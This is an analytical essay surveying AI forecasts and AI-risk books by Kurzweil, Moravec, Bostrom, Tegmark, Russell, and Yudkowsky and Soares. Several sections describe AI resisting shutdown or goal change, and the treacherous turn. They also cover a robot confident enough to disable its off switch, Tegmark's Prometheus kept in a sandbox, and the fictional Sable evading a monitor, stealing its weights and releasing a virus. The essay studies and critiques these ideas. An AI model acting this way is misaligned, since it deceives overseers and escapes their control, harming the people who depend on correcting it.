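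Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast, which he has made repeatedly according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The date goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps it. As of late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians and complete programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. If "everything" means desk work, 2029 is a reasonable date, and AI may get there slightly sooner. The date looks too early if the word also covers plumbing and nursing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* also keeps his forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which has much less evidence to support it. Surgeons do fit brain implants, but in few patients and mostly to restore movement or speech.

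### Whether hardware brings intelligence

Kurzweil was wrong about the hardware but could still be right about 2029, because the two claims are separate, as he knew. In Edge's *The Singularity* he says observers generally accept his view of the hardware but the software is controversial. *The Singularity Is Near* describes brain size and computer capacity as "enabling factors" rather than the sole determinants of intelligence.

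Moravec is one of the few authors in this field who tell readers what would prove them wrong. He writes in *Rise of the Robots* that if computing power does not lead to intelligence, researchers will someday find particular human or animal skills that robots cannot manage even with computers as powerful as a whole brain.

His evidence that the two go together is mostly the history of his own field. He argues that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, barely the level of an insect on his scale, because research groups bought cheaper computers as prices fell. In the 1990s the power available to each program rose several hundredfold, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

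Moravec's chess example is less convincing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power that he assigns to a brain. He thinks it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make the two evenly matched. But nobody had measured how much of that power Kasparov could apply. If a machine with a tenth of Deep Blue's power had won, an estimate of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

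Hardware alone has since proved insufficient. The supercomputers of 2004 had the power that *Mind Children* called for, but none of them thought like a person. Moravec had already argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". AI companies now spend billions of dollars on machines for this purpose, because a single trained program can serve millions of customers.

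Moravec had seen why that would be possible. In the 1998 paper he wrote that big computers at the factory would process large sets of training examples under human supervision, and that companies would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots. Apart from the robots, this is a good description of how companies train and distribute AI models today. He was much less perceptive about the method. His 1991 essay lists neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying how it works, but today's systems learned mostly from text and other data that people produced.

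The order of events also surprised Moravec. He thought robots would repeat the evolution of animals, with a lizard's abilities by 2010, then a mouse's and a monkey's, and human reasoning last. Small robot vacuum cleaners appeared, as he had predicted, but the person-sized robot that could do almost any simple chore did not, and machines could reason well before they could do housework. He did better with another image in the 1998 paper, which compares computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. Computers have mostly acquired skills in that order, though he also put social interaction on a peak, and chatbots reached it early.

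Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, co-founded the company that sold the best known of those vacuum cleaners. He has no objection to the idea that people are machines, and titled his contribution to a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot". He expected machine intelligence to develop gradually, among people who were changing too, rather than arrive in one sudden event. Geraci counts him among the contributors who thought talk of a singularity enormously premature. Most of these contributors accepted that a computer could equal the brain in principle, but thought this was centuries away. Kurzweil responds to such doubts by arguing that people expect progress to continue at a steady rate when it is actually accelerating.

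Kurzweil's predictions about intellectual work have been far closer than those of the contributors who spoke of centuries. Brooks's caution still suits robotics, his own subject, because robots in 2026 remain well behind the programs that write and reason. As a roboticist, he has good reason to notice how much of human ability lies in seeing and handling things.

### Warwick and de Garis

Other researchers believed much the same forecast but hated or dreaded it. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in Britain in 1997 with the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He imagined a 2050 in which machines are in charge and keep people for their labour. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the book's subject as "the threat of robotics".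 Warwick argued that people should keep up with the machines by becoming cyborgs, with computers added to their brains, and he had surgeons implant electronics in his own arm.

Hugo de Garis, who worked on hardware for artificial brains, called superintelligent machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts a war later this century between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them from being built. He expected the war to kill billions of people, but still leaned towards the Cosmists. Geraci cites him for the views that building such machines is morally good and that their rise may be inherent in the laws of physics.

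Readers around 2000 could find the same forecast with at least three moral judgements: Moravec welcomed it, Warwick was alarmed by it, and de Garis thought the machines might be worth a catastrophe. The forecast does not establish which judgement is right. Moravec's depends on the belief that a mind's descent matters more than its body, which a reader can reject while accepting all his numbers. Geraci (2011) objects on these grounds in *Martial bliss* and asks for an ethics of robotics that puts human welfare before that of robots.

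### Geraci's religious reading

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in these books: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Moravec, for example, in a passage collected on organism.earth, regrets that much of our mental life will "simply die with us", and Kurzweil complains about our frail "version 1.0 biological bodies". In these books the new world is virtual, and people enter it as software, which cannot age. Both authors also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them so closely that the copy counts as the person.

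Geraci and Robinson also draw a parallel in timing. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world with a new one, and in Moravec's future, people enjoy a long retirement before machine life takes over.

Religious overtones are easy to find in these books. *Mind Children* calls the coming world "postbiological or even supernatural", in a passage reproduced alongside Rasmus's review of the same title. Kurzweil writes that the religion of his childhood was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". The novelist David Brin praised *Robot* for "a prophet's far-seeing vision", a line quoted in the biography *Hans Moravec*.

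Parts of Geraci's comparison are loose. In an ancient apocalypse God defeats evil, while Moravec's only villain is the human body. Kurzweil calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will strengthen people's destructive inclinations too. Most political manifestos and diet advertisements also move from dissatisfaction through a great change to a better life. Geraci is persuasive about the promises of resurrection and of life without a mortal body, which are much more distinctive.

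He also argues that the religious pattern serves the authors' interests because it gives their books cultural authority and the public a reason to fund robotics. He points to Congress and federal agencies, and to Singularity University, which Kurzweil and others founded at a NASA research park in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

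Kurzweil's forecasts attracted money and students, but it is harder to show that their religious content did. Peter Diamandis, the university's vice-chancellor, gave executives an ordinary business reason to enrol: it would help them see how technology might transform their industries in the next five to ten years. Geraci also reports that many people at Moravec's institute had never discussed his claims, and that most robotics research in the West does not depend on them.

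Geraci uses Japan to show that other stories about robots are possible. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a spirit without being anyone's successor. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928, when the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited a golden automaton resembling a Buddhist sculpture, some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci points out that in Buddhism everything has it, and that Mori does not claim robots will become conscious.

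These examples suggest that nothing in the technology forces people to think of robots as heirs. But Geraci compares American futurists' books with Japanese factory ceremonies and remarks by Japanese engineers, which are different kinds of evidence. He says the subject needs considerably more data.

He writes that the promises shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", and does not say that the religious pattern makes the forecasts false. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who warn that AI will destroy humanity. Thelot, however, concludes from the similarities that their warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

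A warning shouldn't be dismissed just because it fits this pattern, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. In the secular version, scientists divert an approaching asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid warning would also involve a prophecy, a period of trial and a rescue by experts, but people would still want astronomers to check the orbit. Eden, whose think tank had spent years promoting debate about the singularity, objects to critics who dismiss the subject as a "rapture of the nerds" without addressing the arguments.

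The pattern affects how far a reader should trust an author's word. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, and people believe things that comfort them. Kurzweil had co-written a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, so he had an obvious motive for choosing an early date. Anyone who accepts 2045 because a famous inventor said so should take that motive into account, though it makes no difference to someone who checks the calculations. Moravec and Kurzweil wanted the same salvation and used the same kind of calculation, but Moravec's figure for a home computer was about right while Kurzweil's was off by a factor of a hundred.

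## Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell: superintelligence as a problem of control

Moravec and Kurzweil built their books around the date when machines would surpass people. Bostrom (2014) says on the first page of *Superintelligence* that the book is not about exponential growth. He also avoids the word "singularity" because it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopianism.

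Bostrom does give one extrapolation, based on the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in hunter-gatherer times, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. But Bostrom writes that his argument does not depend on such extrapolations. He also remarks that twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction, because it is near enough to get attention and may be about as long as the forecaster has left to work.

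Bostrom is mainly interested in Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He quotes it in full, as does Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017). Much of Bostrom's book, and of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), is about how anyone could meet this condition.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom does not set out his argument as a list, and the reviewer who wrote *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that he often leaves readers to work out the conclusion. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

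1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Most final goals give a machine reason to survive, keep its goals and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
3. A machine that reaches about human level may become far more capable very quickly (a fast takeoff).
4. The first machine to do so could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power that nobody on Earth could stop it.
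5. Good behaviour before that point would not show that the machine was safe, because it might change once it was strong enough (the treacherous turn).
6. So an intelligence explosion could well end in human extinction unless people prevent it.

The last step of Bostrom's argument is more cautious than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, describes it as "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only a serious possibility.

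Bostrom had published the first two premises in a journal paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). There he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that this skill can serve any end. He imagines one AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks goals this simple would be easier to build into a machine than human values. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

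The paperclip machine became the best-known example in the field. The writer Calum Chace retells it in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Roell. A paperclip company builds the first general AI and has it maximise production. The AI has nothing against people, but it notices that they are made of atoms it can use, so it turns them into paperclips and then starts on the other planets.

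Bostrom argues that a truly intelligent machine could still pursue such a goal. Many readers object that it would see that the goal is worthless, or that killing people is wrong. Bostrom answers with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom adds that even if there are objective moral truths, a machine could lack whatever it takes to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

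Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, raised a more practical objection in a review of the book. He argued that a machine that manipulates people well must understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why getting such a machine to behave morally would be technically hard. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argues that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis was right that the understanding would come fairly easily, since language models have learned a great deal about human morality from reading. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so his objection doesn't refute it. The objection bears on how likely a machine is to have a bad goal, which Bostrom has to argue for separately.

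The second premise starts from an agent whose goal lies some way in the future. The agent is more likely to reach that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would not pursue the present one.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's answer to sceptics who say a machine won't resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to fear death: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Dmitri Gallow made a subtler objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and keep their options open. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, so he thinks the premise gives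 Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best. Companies, however, do not choose goals at random. They want machines that finish long tasks, which a machine can't do if someone switches it off.

Bostrom expects an agent to guard its final goals, except in special cases such as adopting a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Even Chace, who warmly recommends the book, overlooks this premise when telling Roell that a superintelligence might reflect on the goals people gave it and replace them with better ones.

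### The speed of a takeoff

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* give Bostrom's three speeds for the passage from human-level machine to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate one likely, and he uses a simple formula to explain what the speed depends on:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

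Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Suppose a machine starts at level 1, and people supply one unit of effort a year. Recalcitrance is 1, so each unit of effort raises the machine by one level. Then suppose the machine takes over the work, and the effort it supplies in a year equals its level.

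| Who supplies the effort | Recalcitrance | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stays at 1 | 2 | 11 |
| The machine | Stays at 1 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| The machine | Equals the machine's level | 2 | 11 |
| The machine | Equals the square of its level | 1.7 | 4.6 |

If improvements stay equally hard to find, a machine that takes over the work of improving itself will progress far faster than it did when people were doing that work. If they get harder in step with the machine's ability, the two effects cancel out and it improves no faster than before. Like Good's paragraph, the formula does not settle which case is real, and in 2014 nobody could measure recalcitrance, the difficulty of finding improvements.

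Davis objected to treating intelligence as a single number that can grow without limit. Bostrom himself had said that his equations were "intended for illustration only". One of his curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that the machine would hit the physical limits of computing by then, if not sooner. MIRI argues that the case doesn't require a single number, only that one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and other abilities. Whether skill at programming would bring skill at physics or persuasion is still an open question, and MIRI lists it as one.

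A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff was weak. Bostrom had suggested that recalcitrance might be low because a new AI could draw on spare hardware and the mass of text people had already written. The participant replied that AI projects had probably used up both by then, and that each could help only once. The argument must therefore depend on a huge rise in optimisation power.

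More recent evidence favours Bostrom somewhat. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers needed to keep it improving has grown, and finds that the software probably improved faster. In its model, this means that AI systems able to automate all AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without extra computing power. The weak point is that it measures effort by counting researchers. They also had far more computing power for experiments each year, which may explain some of the progress.

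### Decisive advantage and the treacherous turn

The fourth premise depends on the third. If the takeoff is slow, rivals have time to catch up, and the first superintelligent machine may be one of several. Davis doubted the premise even for a fast takeoff. He noted that elephants have bigger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison. Running faster, he wrote, only saves time, and squirrels do not rule over turtles just because they are quicker.

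MIRI replied that saving time could be enough. Bostrom notes that transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day. The arithmetic is right, but it uses the speed of a component as the speed of a mind, and a program might need a great many steps for each thought. MIRI also concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, building it could take longer than the thinking, and people would find the machine easier to watch. Much of biology and engineering involves similar delays, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build.

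Bostrom explains the treacherous turn with a story, which a university website reproduces as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems drive trucks and steer military drones, at first with some fatal accidents. The accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in isolation. Its behavior keeps improving as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and humanity is doomed.

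The data in the story misled people because a weak machine with a bad goal does best by cooperating, but no longer gains from it once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom adds a version in which the AI has no plan at the start to deceive anyone. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

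Bostrom's point concerns how a machine acts when it has a reason to pass the test. His premise can look impossible to refute, because bad behaviour shows that a machine is dangerous and good behaviour may be a pretence. But researchers have other kinds of evidence. They can study the machine's internal workings, or look for clumsy attempts at deception in weaker systems. A machine would presumably be bad at deceiving people before it was good at it, so there might well be a warning. The electrode case is harder, because there is nothing to detect until the machine has the idea, and by then it may be capable enough to hide it.

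### Tegmark's story and his twelve futures

Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0* with a fictional story in which the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company, has built an AI called Prometheus that is poor at many things but very good at programming AI systems. The team chose that skill because they believed Good's argument. They start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself, and by nightfall its tenth version is earning money from small online jobs under invented names. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is making about a million dollars a day.

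Prometheus then makes animated films, and the profits pay for a media empire. Prometheus also writes research reports for engineers who don't know where they come from, and the engineers' inventions set off a worldwide boom. The team launches news channels, wins viewers' trust with excellent reporting, and then starts to persuade them. Parties that adopt the team's seven slogans, which include democracy, tax cuts and open borders, win one election after another. In the end an alliance of companies under the team's control does most of what governments used to do, and most voters think their lives have improved.

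The team keeps control of Prometheus throughout the story. They keep it off the internet, run the programs it writes for them inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box, and wipe the box's memory after each job. They give up the market for computer games because a game running on a customer's machine might let Prometheus escape. A few people use an obedient machine to rule everyone else, which is closer to what Wiener feared than to the disaster in Bostrom's book. Tegmark stops before revealing what the team means to do with the world, and asks whether the reader would want this to happen.

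Tegmark's opening was shrewd, because someone who finds the paperclip machine silly can still worry about the Omegas. As a forecast, the story is open to all the objections to a fast takeoff, and Tegmark discusses slower takeoffs in a later chapter. Nautilus also published the opening as *The Last Invention of Man*, which takes its title from I. J. Good.

Later in the book Tegmark describes twelve possible futures. His institute's website summarised them when the book came out, in a list by Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*:

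| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happy while letting them feel in control |
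| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes very little |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it makes, for good or ill |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like animals in a zoo |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity by a method people do not even understand |
| Descendants | AI replaces people, who regard it as a worthy child |
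| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research |
| Reversion | People go back to a life without advanced technology, like the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself by other means first |

Tegmark includes Moravec's future as one of twelve scenarios, "Descendants". People keep a superintelligence under their control only in "Enslaved god", which repeats the Omega story and raises the same doubt about who gives the orders.

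In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) argues that people should ask what they want to happen instead of passively asking what will happen. The survey's questions included whether people wanted superintelligence at all and who should control it. The page reports 14,866 responses, all from people who chose to take part, so the total shows that the invitation worked but does not measure public opinion.

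Tegmark's list of possible futures assumes that people will be able to choose among them. If Bostrom is right, someone has to solve the control problem before most of the pleasant ones become available. Tegmark's story of the Omegas also shows how a small group could take the choice away from everyone else. They build Prometheus in secret because they are convinced that otherwise "someone less idealistic" will build it first, and they don't consult the rest of humanity about the future it wants.

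### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Russell traces the problem to how his own field designs machines. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a definite objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that it achieves it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes this approach in its podcast notes as so obvious that it hardly seems like a design choice.

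Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* pairs his comparison with a household example. Someone who has forgotten to buy meat asks a robot to make a tasty, high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat because it has no way of knowing that the cat is worth more as a pet. A review by the group AI and Faith quotes Russell's conclusion that the standard model works only if the objective is "guaranteed to be complete and correct" or people can easily reset the machine. He expects neither to hold as AI grows more powerful.

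His alternative has three principles, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) compares with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its main source of information about them is what people do.

The second principle gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Russell shows this with an example that Neth (2025) works through in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob is uncertain how much the booking is worth to her and treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely.

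- If Rob books at once, the expected value is the middle of that range, which is 10.
- If Rob switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks first, Alice agrees only when the booking is good for her. The chance of that is 60 percent, and the good values average 30. Otherwise she stops Rob and the value is 0. So asking is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Rob should ask Alice before booking, because she will prevent the bad bookings. Without asking, Rob has a 40 percent chance of making one, with an average loss of 20 points, so asking adds 8 points to the expected result. For the same reason, Rob should leave its off switch alone, because Alice will use it only when Rob is about to do something she doesn't want.

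Russell had proved the general result with Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues. A robot that shares a human's goals never does worse by deferring to her, so long as she judges correctly, and it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether its plan would help or harm her.

### When the robot should stop asking

The proof depends on Alice judging well. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 18 − 26e in Russell's example, so Rob should still ask unless she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. But Neth considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the booking is worth between −10 and +90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if Alice is wrong even 1.3 percent of the time.

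Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her, and a realistic robot would allow for all three possibilities. A constant error rate is a pessimistic assumption, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and they still find that a robot sure of its plan should sometimes override the human.

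Sometimes people would want a machine that its user can't switch off. One example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The trouble is that the machine decides who else shouldn't be able to switch it off. Neth discusses another of Russell's cases, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in its plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it will go ahead without asking.

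The machine also has to remain uncertain about what people want, yet under Russell's third principle it keeps learning about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot gains less from deferring as its uncertainty shrinks, and gains nothing once it is certain. *The Off-Switch Game* partly answers this problem by noting that a robot sure of what people want may still lack some fact that they know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model and confirms that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch if the human's judgement is imperfect. Another reworking, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), starts from Russell's three principles and notes that researchers have struggled to design a machine that is both useful and willing to be shut down.

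Neth's most damaging point is about the robot's starting beliefs. Whether the robot defers depends on the range of values it begins with, and choosing the right range for all of human life may be as hard as writing down the right objective, the job Russell wanted to spare designers. Neth accepts the general idea of machines that learn what people want as they go along. He denies that anyone has proved such machines safe, though Russell uses the phrase "provably beneficial" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

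The theory also differs from the machines that companies build. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. The AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout reviewed *Human Compatible* enthusiastically, but later added a note warning that he had been wrong to treat rewards as goals. He now thinks that rewards shape a system during training without becoming its goal. If so, designers can't simply install Russell's first principle or a goal of making paperclips.

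### Tone, remedy and hope

Bostrom is the gloomiest of the three. He hopes that by the time people can set off an intelligence explosion, they will also have the mastery to "make the detonation survivable". Gaining that mastery falls to a small number of researchers, and ordinary readers can do little besides worry or change careers. Chace admires the book but calls it hard going.

Tegmark writes cheerfully that life could flourish for billions of years and spread through the cosmos, and he tells readers that the outcome is up to them. His remedy is a public conversation that anyone can join. This is the vaguest of the three remedies, because a conversation can end without a decision.

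Russell treats the problem as a fault in engineering design. His remedy is the most specific of the three, which makes it the easiest to criticise. It also offers practical hope, since researchers could fix the fault and keep the benefits of AI. None of the three books calls for a halt to AI research.

Russell also had an authority that the other two lacked. In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of *Life 3.0*, Impett places Tegmark in a line of physicist popularisers that runs from Carl Sagan to Neil deGrasse Tyson, and warns against thinking that the AI safety movement developed among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider, because his own textbook teaches the standard model he attacks. He meant his book for general readers but also hoped, in a line TurnTrout quotes, to persuade AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions".

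Russell's criticism of fixed objectives deserves extra weight because, as a textbook author, he knows how researchers specify objectives. His expertise is a poorer guide to when superintelligence might arrive. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) himself describes the breakthroughs that would lead to general-purpose AI as much harder to predict than the field's progress over the next decade.

By 2025 philosophers were treating parts of these books as one argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the standard case for existential risk before assessing its critics. They use Russell's King Midas analogy and Bostrom's account of why a machine would resist correction, and they add Good's intelligence explosion to explain why people could not regain control. They cite *Life 3.0* only for its range of possible futures.

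## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the case for stopping

Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell hoped that researchers would solve the control problem while work on AI continued. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this is hopeless. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they ask governments to stop the work worldwide, for decades if necessary. Their institute, MIRI, used the book's publication to campaign for this.

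Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk. He soon decided that this was dangerous and turned the organisation towards prevention.

### From training to extinction

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure, then spend months running an algorithm that adjusts the numbers as it processes trillions of words. The finished numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can read 500 billion of them and tell how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". According to Kraus, they compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

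Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training gives a machine goals. They say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it does things that help it win, such as protecting its queen. Companies are trying to build agents that pursue long tasks on their own, and the two argue that this means training machines to "want" things more in this sense.

They spend most of their effort on the third step, the claim that a machine's final goals will not be the ones its developers intended. They rely mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people crave ice cream, use contraception and join celibate religious orders. Similarly, developers may reward an AI for being helpful and get one whose preferences match helpfulness only under training conditions.

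A superintelligence with such preferences would have little use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would no more happen to create a world of flourishing humans than people happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. They reject the suggestion that it might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to win any conflict with humans, much as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody has imagined.

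The last step in the argument is that humanity gets one attempt. Engineers can test and correct an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is strong enough, their methods must already work, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the job to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the defenders missed.

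This is a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom's, who called extinction a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the authors' probability at around 95 to 99 percent, though they are reluctant to give a number. It is hard to justify that much confidence with an argument that has many steps. If five steps are each 90 percent likely, given the ones before, the conclusion is 59 percent likely. For the conclusion to be 95 percent likely, each step has to be about 99 percent likely.

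### Parables, a story and a website

The book is about 60,000 words long and has three parts: the argument, a story about an extinction, and what to do. Most chapters open with a parable. In one of them, gods compete by sponsoring species, and the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The others can't see how, since his apes have no claws or poison. The redwood-god argues that an ape can't think its way into orbit, because its metabolism doesn't produce rocket fuel.

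The redwood-god story is a funny way to make readers feel that intelligence can bring power in ways no onlooker would guess. But readers laugh at the redwood-god because they already know about the moon landing, and nobody has that kind of hindsight about AI.

Another set of stories concerns Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep its users chatting. In the first version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to tell it how delightful the conversation is. In the second, it kills everyone and builds artificial chat partners, which it prefers to people. In the third, it finds that strings of nonsense text satisfy it more than conversation does, as opioids can satisfy a person more than the things they imitate. In the fourth, it likes its partners angry, for reasons no one could have foreseen.

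In the first version of the Mink story, the machine does what its owners literally asked, like Wiener's monkey's paw and Bostrom's paperclip machine. Yudkowsky and Soares use the later versions to argue that developers won't get even a machine that follows their literal request. This is their main departure from the earlier books, and the Mink stories explain it well to a reader who has never heard of machine learning.

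The long story in the middle of the book follows an AI called Sable. Its makers run it on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller AI watching to make sure it doesn't try to improve itself. Sable drifts into a way of thinking the monitor can't follow and plants its aims in the version the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal the numbers that make up Sable, rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, humanity hands Sable enormous computing power, which it uses to become a full superintelligence that no longer needs people.

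Alexander, who recommends the book, thought this read like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". His more serious complaint was that Sable becomes dangerous through an invented "parallel scaling technique" that suddenly makes it much cleverer. The story assumes AI will jump like that, which more moderate researchers dispute. Kraus found the bystanders just as hard to believe. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, no government has regulated AI, and nobody suspects a machine during a plague that lasts for years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents Sable only as an example, so an implausible plot weakens the story more than the argument.

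Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their answers to objections on a website. They explain in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the whole core argument, while the online pages take up particular questions and aren't meant to be read straight through. This keeps the book short and quick to read. It also leaves out much of the evidence, including their main list of real AI systems behaving badly, so people who read only the book get its parables without most of the cases that might support them.

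### The treaty

The authors' remedy is an international agreement modelled on nuclear arms control. The website includes a full draft, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers admit that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency and limit the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI:

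| Training run, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report it first; the agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

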